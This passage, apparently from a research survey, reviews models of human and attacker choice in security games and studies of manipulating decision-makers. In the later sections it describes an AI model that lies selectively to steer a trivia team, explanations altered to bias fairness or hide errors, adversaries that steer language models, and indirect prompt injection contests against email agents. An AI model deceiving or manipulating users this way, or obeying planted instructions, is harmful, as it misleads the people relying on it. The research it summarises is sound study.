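Here the attacker adds the chance of a guard and the penalty with separate weights, although the correct way to judge the risk would be to multiply them. The researchers suggest that people may use simple rules of thumb like this. With λ set to 1, the weights that best fitted their data were −9.85 for the chance of a guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points therefore cuts the odds of an attack on that target by 63 percent, and the reward would have to rise by 2.7 points to offset this.

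The models can disagree sharply about the same choice. Take two new gates, D and E, with the same average value to the attacker.

| | Gate D | Gate E |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a guard | 50% | 20% |
| Reward for success | 10 | 4 |
| Penalty if caught | −4 | −1 |
| Average value | 3 | 3 |
| Prospect | −0.02 | 1.56 |
| Subjective utility | −1.83 | −0.64 |

Under ordinary quantal response, half of all attackers choose each gate. All of them choose E under prospect theory, and 77 percent do under the subjective-utility model. A defender who uses the strong Stackelberg convention would expect every attacker to choose whichever gate is better for the defender.

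Later experiments supported prospect theory's claim that people distort probabilities, but contradicted its account of how they do so. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe games in which people played poachers over several rounds. Fitting the weighted sum to these choices gave a positive weight on the chance of a guard, as if guards attracted poachers, although people mostly attacked lightly or moderately guarded places. Adding a curve for how people perceive probability dealt with this problem, but the curve showed people underweighting low and medium probabilities and overweighting high ones, the opposite of the pattern in prospect theory. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports a curve that contradicts prospect theory, and finds that models combining such a curve with subjective utility predicted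 people's choices better.

### Eight gates and three guards

Yang and colleagues tested the models with an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw eight gates protected by three guards, the chance of a guard at each gate, and the rewards and penalties for both sides. Each player chose one gate to attack and earned or lost a cent per point, on top of a 50-cent fee. The main experiment had 70 games, with seven sets of payoffs and ten defences for each set, and at least 80 people played each game.

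Three of the defences used quantal response or a close variant. All three did significantly better than the strong Stackelberg defence in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and better than a defence based on prospect theory's usual parameters in all seven. Their advantage came from predicting how players' choices would be distributed across the gates. The most likely target is the same gate under both quantal response and perfect rationality, and 67 percent of players chose a different one. But the distance between predicted and actual shares of attacks was 0.22 or 0.23 for ordinary quantal response, depending on λ, compared with 0.76 for perfect rationality and 0.81 for prospect theory.

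A tie between targets can hurt the defender when the attackers are real people. With one set of payoffs, the strong Stackelberg defence made all eight gates worth about 1 to the attacker. An attacker who broke the tie in the defender's favour would have chosen gate 2, where the defender could expect to gain 5.8, but only 11 percent of players chose it. The most popular choice, with 27 percent, was gate 8, which had no guard and a certain reward of 1. Calculated from the payoffs and choices that Yang and colleagues publish, the defender's average loss was about 0.2, close to the 0.3 it would have lost if players had chosen gates at random. With the same payoffs, the quantal response defence with λ at 0.76 gained about 1.3.

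An older method called COBRA also allows for mistakes. It accounts for any attacker choice within a fixed margin of the best one and largely ignores the rest. With these payoffs, it left gate 6 unguarded, and 14 percent of players attacked that gate. The defender lost 6 each time.

In two further sets of payoffs, the basic quantal response defence had a related weakness, as it put few guards at a gate where a successful attack would do the defender great harm. More than 10 percent of players chose that gate. It was better protected by a variant that assumed an extra attraction to the least guarded gate, and this variant also did significantly better overall.

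### Avoiding a model of the attacker

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduces MATCH, a method meant to protect the defender against an attacker's mistakes without predicting them. MATCH still assumes that the attacker's best choice is the most likely one, but it limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker chooses something else. If a mistake reduces the attacker's payoff by 1, it can reduce the defender's payoff by at most β compared with the expected attack. A very large β gives the strong Stackelberg commitment, while a β of zero protects only against the worst case.

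In the three-gate example with β at 1, MATCH puts the guard at A 46 percent of the time. The defender loses 1.6 if the attack is on A and 3.5 if it is on B. An attacker who chooses B instead of A gets 1.8 less, and the defender loses an extra 1.8. MATCH's commitment is almost the same as the best one for λ = 1, though MATCH never uses λ.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal response defence in 104 settings of the eight-gate game, with 363 people playing 8,823 games. They fixed β at 1 without tuning and set λ at about 0.75 from earlier data. In 100 new sets of payoffs, chosen to cover the range from similar defences to very different ones, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. In 83 of the 100, people's choices differed significantly from the quantal response predictions.

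Poor calibration was part of the trouble. The researchers took 15 of the payoff sets that MATCH had won and estimated λ separately for each. The estimates ran from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value that fitted one set could be badly wrong for another. They then had 41 people play against defences built with the new estimates. MATCH still did significantly better in eight of the 15, and quantal response in none. The test favoured MATCH because it used only payoff sets that MATCH had already won. But the quantal response predictions still failed to fit people's choices in all 15, so a better λ could not have solved the whole problem.

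### A better account of what people value

Nguyen and colleagues kept the quantal response formula but replaced average value with subjective utility, a weighted sum. They estimated its three weights from only ten games played by 33 people. In a separate test on 100 sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were consistent with people's choices in 51 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the sum lowered the new model's result to 44 percent.

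They then compared the resulting defence with MATCH in new experiments. Across the whole study, 547 people played 11,102 games. Each row of the table covers 22 sets of payoffs and counts only statistically significant wins.

| Players and game | Subjective-utility defence better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
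| Online workers, 24 gates, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were slightly more consistent than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. At these values, an expert choosing between two options that differed in average value by one point would pick the better one 71 percent of the time, and a worker 68 percent. Against the experts, the subjective-utility defence did better than a perfect-rationality defence in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly better in 19.

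The weights from the eight-gate game carried over only partly to the larger game, which had 24 gates and nine guards. Estimating them again from 388 choices raised the number of significant wins from eight to 11. The new weights were −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34. They were all larger in magnitude than the old ones, but their order of importance was the same.

These results don't show that modelling the attacker is always better than robust optimisation. When the researchers gave MATCH the subjective-utility function and tuned β, its record against their own defence improved from one win and 13 losses to three wins and five losses. Much of their defence's original advantage therefore came from knowing what people respond to, which a robust method can use too.

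A defender with enough records could try to learn the attacker's behaviour without choosing one of these models first. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, 2021) trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from a proposed defence and the results of past attacks. The method worked well in simulated network-inspection games, with 5,000 examples for each game. The simulated attackers followed quantal response, prospect theory or a rule that pulls every perceived probability towards an even split. The test attackers followed the same rule as those in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the attacker's behaviour changes.

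### Decoys that end in a tie

The question of ties came up again in work on cyber deception. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who places decoys in a network to trap an intruder. Here the defender deceives the attacker, which reverses the usual roles. The defender chooses how often to put a decoy at each point, and the attacker sees these frequencies and picks one point to attack.

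The smaller network has eight points, each with a different known vulnerability. Five of the vulnerabilities are in software, including the Log4Shell flaw in a widely used logging program, and three are in physical equipment such as an industrial controller. The larger network has 16 points, with backup copies of most of these systems. The researchers scored the vulnerabilities in each network under two versions of the standard severity scale, which gave four games.

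In each game, they calculated the best defence for six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each defence against simulated attackers with the same six values. The quantal defence did better than the strong Stackelberg defence in all 144 combinations, most of which assumed the wrong λ.

The researchers had expected the quantal defence to win by spreading decoys more widely, but mostly it spread them no more widely than the strong Stackelberg defence. In the larger network under the newer severity scale, both defences used decoys at the same five points, in nearly the same proportions. These were three servers with the Log4Shell flaw and two gateways with another flaw. The strong Stackelberg defence made all five equally attractive, and its predicted payoff of −76.92 depended on attackers choosing whichever of them was best for the defender. The simulated attackers split their attacks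 evenly, and the payoff was between −77.41 and −77.45. The quantal defence's proportions had been calculated to allow for that split.

Rahman and colleagues prove that, as λ grows, the payoff of the strong Stackelberg defence approaches the plain average over the tied targets, just as the loss in the three-gate example approaches 3 instead of 1. The shortfall depends on how much the defender's payoffs differ across the tied targets. Under the newer scale, the payoffs at the five tied targets differed by 1.3, and the shortfall was about 0.5. Under the older scale, nine targets were tied, with payoffs from −63.1 to −91.7, and the defender expected −63.1 but got about −80.

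The effect of λ was also similar to the gates example. In the smaller network under the newer scale, a defender who knew λ received a payoff of −47.34 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1). The payoff fell to its lowest value, −51.19, at λ = 0.5, then rose towards the strong Stackelberg value of −48.94 as the attacker became more reliable and so easier to steer.

### How large the gain is

The paper's reported gains of 46 to 175 percent come from a test separate from the 144 combinations. In that test, the researchers tried 25 configurations of the larger network, varying five settings, such as the reward for trapping an attacker. The quantal defence won in all 25. In the 36 combinations for which the paper prints every result, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1 percent. The 25 configurations each used their own payoff scale, and a percentage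 gain depends on where zero falls on the scale, so the larger figures are a poor measure of how much a defender would benefit. Rahman and colleagues call the absolute margins modest and emphasise their consistency more.

They also tested attackers who don't follow the quantal response formula. A defence built for λ = 2 did better than the strong Stackelberg defence against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, including some with a different kind of random error. Its largest advantage, 1.08 points, was against an attacker who always chose whichever near-best target hurt the defender most. It did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four attackers who chose a single best target all or most of the time, and the two defences did about equally well against the other two attackers. The strong Stackelberg defence does well when the attacker happens to choose the target that the defence assumes.

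All of these tests simulated attackers with formulas, and no people took part. Each attacker made a single attack, and none learned from experience. Both networks use the same eight vulnerabilities, so results on the larger one do not independently confirm those on the smaller.

The values of λ come from experiments on physical security, where payoffs ran from −10 to 10. In the decoy games, a successful attack can be worth about 100 to the attacker. Because λ depends on the units of the payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 in these games is as precise as one with λ = 5 in the same games with payoffs a tenth as large. The range of 0.5 to 50 may therefore leave out attackers as error-prone as the people in the experiments.

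The formula also treats identical machines as separate options. If the three-gate example had a second copy of gate A, also worth 2, the predicted chance that the attacker chooses either copy would be 59 percent at λ = 1, compared with 42 percent for A alone. A real intruder might see the copies as one option and choose between them only afterwards. Most ties in the larger network are between such copies, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that the next step is a model that groups them.

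## Attackers trained on models of human choice

An attacker can learn to predict a defender's mistakes. The attacker who used false alarms to teach the server's operator to ignore real ones could plan the attack by hand, because the operator followed a simple, known rule. Nobody knows exactly what rule a real person follows, but an attacker can fit a model to records of people's past choices, practise on the model and then try the resulting strategy on people.

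### Practising on a copy

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, do this in three steps.

The first step is to fit a recurrent neural network to the choices of people doing a task with no attacker present. A recurrent network carries a short list of numbers, its internal state, from one trial to the next. After each trial it updates this state using the person's choice, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. It then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to make this sum, taken over all trials and people, as small as possible:

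−Σ log(probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice).

A choice the network rated at 80 percent adds 0.22 to the sum, and one rated at 20 percent adds 1.61. The trained network is the learner model, which stands in for a person in the next step. Unlike quantal response or prospect theory, it doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance how people choose. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had argued that the usual formulas for learning may miss patterns in behaviour because of the assumptions they make. They demonstrated the networks on 101 people, two-thirds of whom had depression or bipolar disorder.

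The second step trains an adversary against the learner model by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The adversary receives the learner model's internal state and decides which choices will be rewarded, or what will appear on the screen next. It scores a point whenever the learner model does what the attacker wants. Because training maximises the total score over the whole task, the adversary can learn to give something up early to gain more later. This takes more practice than people could supply, and in the first experiment the researchers trained candidate adversaries for up to 900,000 steps.

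In the third step, the adversary interacts with new people. The learner model now receives each person's choices and rewards instead of making choices itself, and updates its internal state. The adversary uses that state to set the next reward.

### Twenty-five rewards on each side

In the first experiment, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each side would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the task, so a side with only 20 rewards after trial 95 had to pay on all of the last five. Within this limit, the adversary tried to make people prefer one side, called the target.

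Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target 70 percent of the time, whereas people with no preference would have chosen it 50 percent of the time. The learner model chose the target 76.4 percent of the time, so the bias in people was about three-quarters as large as in the simulation. The researchers suggest that the two groups may have differed.

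The adversary's main tactic works because people see the result only for the side they choose. A reward on the side they don't choose still counts towards the 25. When the learner model predicts a 90 percent chance that a person will choose the target, a reward on the other side has only a 10 percent chance of being found. If the adversary could place all 25 at such moments, a person would find 2.5 of them on average, compared with 12.5 for someone choosing at random.

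In one simulation, the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the learner was choosing the target consistently, the adversary used up the other side's rewards and rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved target rewards for later. If the learner switched away, a burst of rewards on the target brought it back. Another simulated learner tended to try the other side once and return to the target if it got no reward. The adversary withheld the reward on each try, then assigned one to the other side on the next trial, after the learner had returned to the target.

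### How much the fitted model contributes

An adversary does much worse against a kind of learner it wasn't trained on. Before working with people, Dezfouli and colleagues tested the method on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps an estimate of each option's value and moves it towards each new reward. The adversary trained for Q-learning got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the one trained for people got a model of Q-learning to choose the target only 55.2 percent of the time, and the one trained for Q-learning got the model of people to choose it 58.1 percent of the time.

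*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the two-sided task and found the same problem with rewards fixed in advance. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each side. In simulations, a Q-learner chose the target 64 percent of the time under a schedule optimised for the correct model. Under a schedule optimised for a different model, it did so 53 percent of the time, slightly less than the 55 percent under a schedule based on simple intuition.

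However, an attacker may not need a fitted model. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe hand-written rules that they entered in a competition on the same task. The rules are based on the assumption that people like regularity. They first reward every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. The pattern stops if the person tries the other side and resumes after they commit to the target again. The rules place most of the other side's rewards when the person is likely to stay with the target, and any left over at the end.

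The 262 people who faced these rules chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the trained adversary. The rules beat every other entry in the competition, including those that fixed their rewards in advance. Among the fixed schedules, the approach based on quantitative models was the most successful, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*. The trained adversary's result is therefore weak evidence that the network captured something about people that a psychologist would have missed. The practical advantage of training an adversary is that an attacker can repeat the procedure on a new task without first working out how people approach it.

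The harm to participants was also small. People who faced the hand-written rules won about 25 rewards on average, the same as they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, and the rest won 24.6, a difference of about three cents. Preferring one of two equally generous options is not a serious mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that the same tactics would work when a wrong choice would do real harm.

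A learner model may also overstate what an attack will achieve. The model was trained only on ordinary sequences of rewards, while the adversary searches for whatever sequence the model responds to most strongly. For some of these sequences, the model will predict people's choices incorrectly. Dezfouli and colleagues limited this risk by using small networks, with ten units for the two-sided task. They also suggest collecting people's responses to the attack, refitting the model and repeating the process.

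*Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) supports fitting models to less ordinary data. A recurrent network trained on adversarially constructed tasks followed people's average choices more closely than one trained on random tasks, even though the latter had a third more data. But this trial-by-trial comparison used only two sequences.

### Slips and investments

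The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' second experiment had much less control and information. On each of 350 trials, people saw a symbol and had to press the space bar unless it was the rare symbol, which appeared on 10 percent of trials. The adversary could only choose when the rare symbol appeared, and it received no information about how a person was responding, so it couldn't adapt to individuals.

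The researchers fitted the learner model to 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others. These people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random. The adversary placed more rare symbols towards the end, when people in the original data had been more likely to press by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors in either condition. If the attack pushed some people past that limit, the 2.2-error difference understates its effect.

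The third experiment was a game of ten rounds between an investor and a trustee. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and sends some of them to the trustee. The trustee receives triple the amount sent and returns some of it. To fit the learner model, the researchers had 232 people play the investor with a trustee whose repayments were random. People generally invested more after a generous repayment.

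The researchers then trained two adversaries to play the trustee, a selfish one that tried to earn as much as possible and a fair one that tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. Against 209 people, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. It repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round, when the investor's trust could no longer earn it anything. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75 percent to encourage larger investments.

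The fair adversary, which played 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players than either of the others. It too had to build trust first. If the investor sends x units and gets r back, the investor ends the round with 20 − x + r and the trustee with 3x − r. These are equal when

r = 2x − 10.

If the investor sends 10, the trustee should return 10 of the 30 it receives to make their earnings equal. If the investor sends less than 5, they earn more than the trustee even when the trustee returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore made high repayments early to encourage investments large enough to make equal earnings possible.

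### Explanations designed for their effect

Many people now make decisions with AI advice, which gives attackers another way to influence them. The advice often comes with an explanation, such as a score for how much each fact about a person counted for or against the recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed only these scores and kept the recommendations the same.

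The study used four tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased and whether a text was toxic. For each task, the researchers recruited between 42 and 80 people and fitted a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. The networks predicted between 65 and 79 percent of decisions correctly.

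The attacker then searches for the explanation that the network predicts is most likely to produce the decision the attacker wants. The scores must still add up to a total that supports the AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and its real scores are +0.5 for education, +0.3 for occupation and −0.1 for working hours. An attacker who wants the user to disagree could show +0.4, +0.1 and −0.45. The total is still above zero, but the score for working hours now gives the user a strong reason to doubt the prediction. The search starts from random numbers and needs no access to the AI, so the explanation may have little to do with how the AI reached its recommendation.

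Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions less fair. In the reoffending task, for example, they chose explanations to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In each task, between 65 and 92 people saw the manipulated explanations, and others saw standard ones with the same recommendations. One measure of unfairness was the difference between groups in how often people wrongly answered "yes". The manipulation significantly widened this gap in the income and reoffending tasks, but the evidence was weaker in the toxicity task. In the political bias task, the significant effect was on the gap in wrong "no" answers.

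People rated the manipulated explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything unusual. But each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Similar ratings are also only indirect evidence about whether anyone became suspicious.

Li and Yin also used the same search to help people by changing its target to a more accurate decision, which they estimated by combining human and AI judgements. Accuracy rose significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80 percent of the time. This makes it less likely that the earlier effect came only from showing people strange explanations. It also means that a company that collects user data to improve its explanations would have what an attacker needs.

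### An assistant that lies some of the time

Li and Yin's attacker treated each decision separately. An assistant that gives false answers over a longer period has to consider how each lie affects its reputation. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a trivia game with 25 teams of three students and an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered a question individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the options. Each player then divided influence points among the three players and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right.

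Suppose every player divides the points equally, and one of the three players is wrong. The team scores 75 percent of the maximum if the assistant is right and 50 percent if it is wrong. A lie lowers the team's score more when the players trust the assistant more, but it also reduces that trust once the answer is revealed.

The researchers built two models of how trust changes. The first, adapted from psychology, treats trust as a quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of

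(1 + w₁ × right answers) / (2 + w₁ × right answers + w₂ × wrong answers),

where w₁ and w₂ set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an average trust of 0.64. One lie lowers this to 0.56, and the assistant then needs four right answers to recover. The model turns these levels of trust into shares of each player's points. The second model is a neural network that predicts the shares from the round number, who was right and how well everyone did over the last five rounds.

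For the first 10 rounds, the assistant behaved honestly and was right 75 percent of the time. For the next 15, an algorithm used one of the two models to decide when the assistant should lie. When it lied, the assistant supported the most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong in that round. It gave the right answer whenever all three players were right.

The 13 teams that faced the neural-network attacker scored significantly less per round than teams did without an attack (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the psychological attacker also scored less, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). With so few teams, a real but smaller effect could easily produce that result. The difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05), but they differed in more than their models of trust. The psychological attacker planned to the end of the game, while the neural-network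 attacker planned five rounds ahead, and they maximised different measures of harm. The rounds without an attack always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the lower scores. Without a comparison attacker that lied at random, the experiment can't show how much the planning added.

The neural network predicted the division of points best. The psychological model did worse on this measure than assuming equal shares, although a later abstract of *Learning to Lie* describes it as not too far behind.

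Musaffar and colleagues also gave the teams' records and chat logs to four language models from 2024 and early 2025 and had them divide the points. All four scored significantly less in the attacked rounds. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams over the whole game, and the other three did slightly worse. Scores fell the most for the two models that reason step by step, mainly because they had done best in the honest rounds.

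People learned to distrust the assistant, and under the neural network's attack they gave steadily fewer points to its chosen answer. But the researchers conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent significant harm, and teams didn't learn to favour their best player instead. Players also had an unusually good chance to catch a liar, because the game revealed the right answer after every round. In many real decisions, the right answer becomes clear much later or never, so the assistant may lose less trust by lying. Attacking would also be harder, because the attacker's model relies on the same information about who was right.

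### Making errors harder to see

An attacker can keep more of a user's trust by making wrong answers look well supported. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this in *When AI Persuades* with 205 people, without using a fitted model of their behaviour. Each person saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in various styles, and people rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

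After each rating, people gave their reason, and in about 65 percent of cases they said they had relied on the explanation. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a significant difference. When people relied on what they already knew, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, though, trust was about 0.37 lower for wrong answers. People also weren't randomly assigned to rely on the explanation, and those who recognised an error would naturally have given their own knowledge as the reason.

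People trusted wrong answers most when they had trouble checking them. On easy questions, wrong answers got an average trust rating of 3.69, compared with 4.98 for right answers. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business, but much less in mathematics, history and law. The most persuasive explanations tended to resemble expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less persuasive.

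Average trust fell from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end, a small drop given that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Unlike the trivia teams, these people judged answers mostly by how they looked. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to almost 2 after ten detected errors in a row. But they counted an error as detected whenever someone rated a wrong answer 3 or less, so people who rated everything low would produce long runs of "detected" errors. The study measured stated trust and did not require people to make a decision based on the answers.

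### Errors meant to be seen

Some attackers want defenders to notice an AI adviser's errors. If the adviser is good, an attacker can do harm by making the defender stop listening to it.

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 225 people who identified birds with help from an AI that was 96 percent accurate. The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the AI would get them wrong. For some participants they chose the five at random, and for others they chose pictures they expected people to feel sure about. They predicted this confidence from the answers of 179 other people, using how often those people agreed on a bird as a stand-in for how sure they felt.

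Everyone then saw ten more pictures, and the AI was right about all of them. People who had seen it fail on pictures they felt sure about agreed with it significantly less often (p = 0.031). The effect was small, with the choice of pictures explaining about 2 percent of the variation between people. Their stated trust was also lower, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07). It made no clear difference whether the AI's wrong answer was a random bird or the one least like the picture.

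Lu and colleagues then designed an attacker that chooses when to cause an error. It can't observe a person's trust directly, so it uses a hidden Markov model in which the person moves between a few levels of trust. Each time the person accepts or rejects the AI's advice, the attacker updates the probability it assigns to each level. In the tests, the attacker gained 0.5 for each rejection and received a penalty for each attack. If the penalty is 0.3, an attack has to cause at least 0.6 extra rejections on average to be worthwhile, including rejections on later tasks.

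When the cost of an attack was moderate, this attacker did better than attackers that struck at random, on every task, or only on tasks that people felt sure about. When the cost was low, it did about as well as attacking every time, and when the cost was high, about as well as never attacking. These results come only from simulations. In the main test, the simulated people followed a hidden Markov model fitted to the bird experiment, the same kind of model that the attacker used to predict them. The attacker also did better than the alternatives against a simulated population with two types of people, one sceptical of AI and one generally willing to rely on it.

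The bird experiment also suggests where to concentrate protection. Lu and colleagues recommend making the AI especially robust on tasks people feel sure about, or placing decoys among those tasks to catch attackers. Protecting these tasks matters even though people can do them without help, because people use them to judge whether to trust the AI on tasks they can't check.

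## Testing AI models as the target of influence

Dezfouli and colleagues' method needs only a record of past choices, so a tester can use it on a language model as easily as on a person. A language model can also repeat the same game hundreds of times at little cost.

### Two planets

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 on two of the tasks that people had done. In each run of the first task, the model played a space explorer and chose 100 times between visiting Planet X and Planet Y. The prompt listed the results of its earlier visits.

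The researchers began with 100 runs of GPT-4 and 200 of each other model, in which each planet gave a reward a quarter of the time. They fitted a recurrent network to each model's choices and trained an adversary against each network. Each adversary had the same limit on rewards as in the human version, and its target was Planet X.

| Model | Chose Planet X without the adversary | Chose Planet X with the adversary |
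|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

People facing an adversary of this kind chose the target 70 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-3.5. The other three models were easier to steer because they rarely changed their choices. After finding nothing on a planet, they switched about 40 percentage points less often than people did. For GPT-3.5, the difference was about 13 points.

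This rigidity helps the adversary, whose main tactic is to waste the other option's rewards when the learner isn't choosing it. GPT-3.5 was harder to influence because it started to explore once the target's rewards ran out.

The adversary may not have needed much training to achieve this. In runs without the adversary, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 usually settled on one planet, though not always the same one, so rewarding early choices of the target planet might have been enough. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing a simple rule of that kind against the adversary, and hand-written rules had matched the trained adversary when the players were people.

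In the second task, the trust game, GPT-3.5 was the easiest to exploit. Over ten rounds, the selfish adversary made 377 units from GPT-3.5, compared with 273 from people. It made 205 from Gemini-1.5, which earned 224. Investments are tripled, so each unit invested adds two to the players' combined earnings. The totals for Gemini-1.5 therefore imply that it invested about 11 of its 20 units per round and got back about 40 percent of the tripled amount.

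GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the adversary ended up with less than they did. This caution also limited their own earnings, because an investor who sends nothing finishes with only 200. When the adversary was trying to equalise earnings, both sides earned less than they could have with a more trusting investor. A model's resistance to manipulation in one task is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

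### Slow to learn and quick to settle

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found the same tendency to stick with one option in GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model. The models again chose between two planets, but with no adversary. When both planets gave a reward a quarter of the time and the models ran at their least random setting, they chose one planet at least 80 percent of the time in 90 to 97 percent of runs. After a visit with no reward, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets 3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 switched 9 percent of the time.

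To explain this, the researchers fitted a standard learning model. After a visit to planet a with reward r, the estimated value V(a) changes by

A × (r − V(a)),

where A is the learning rate. The choice between the planets then follows the quantal response rule, with τ in place of λ. The typical learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and τ was almost exactly 5, the highest value that the researchers allowed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

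The fitted rule probably understates how firmly the models stuck to their choices. If a reward counts as 1, a planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. With τ at 5, the model would choose it over a planet valued at zero only 78 percent of the time, which implies far more switching than the researchers observed. A plain habit of repeating the last choice might explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding one to the rule.

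An attacker could exploit these habits. The models almost always chose Planet X on the first visit, so an attacker who controls the labels or the order of the options may control the first choice, and an early reward tends to keep the model on that choice. The attacker could then make the chosen option worse with little risk that the model would check the alternative. Making the model's answers more random is a possible defense, but it can greatly reduce the model's rewards. When one planet gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, the most random setting made Gemini-2.5 switch more often, but its rewards fell from 74 per run to 50.

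GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 date from 2025, so these figures may not describe current models. A tester can repeat the procedure on any newer model that will answer X or Y.

### Text that an agent obeys

Most attackers can't set an AI model's rewards, but many can put text where the model will read it. Companies now use language models as agents that read emails, web pages and files, then send messages, edit code or make payments. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this material and the agent follows them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the problem to the fact that agents usually receive their developers' instructions and outside data as a single input, with no clear line between them.

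In the server example, this would be like an operator who finds an order in the log to leave the server running, and obeys it. The order doesn't have to change the operator's estimate of p, because the operator is no longer using p to decide.

A test of prompt injection has to specify what the attacker controls, what counts as success and how many tries the attacker gets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest organised by the security company Gray Swan. Contestants controlled one passage in one outside source, such as the body of an email. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read.

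In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Contestants could make many attempts and see the results before submitting one for judging. Real attackers usually know less about the conversation than contestants did, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks.

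### What a 1 percent success rate means

Suppose each try has a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63,

or 63 percent. An agent that handles thousands of outside messages a day could face that many tries before lunch.

The calculation assumes that the chance of success is the same on every try. Published rates are usually averages over many scenarios, and an average of 1 percent could come from one scenario in which the attack always works and 99 in which it never does. In a scenario picked at random, an attacker would then have a 1 percent chance of success however many times they repeated the attack.

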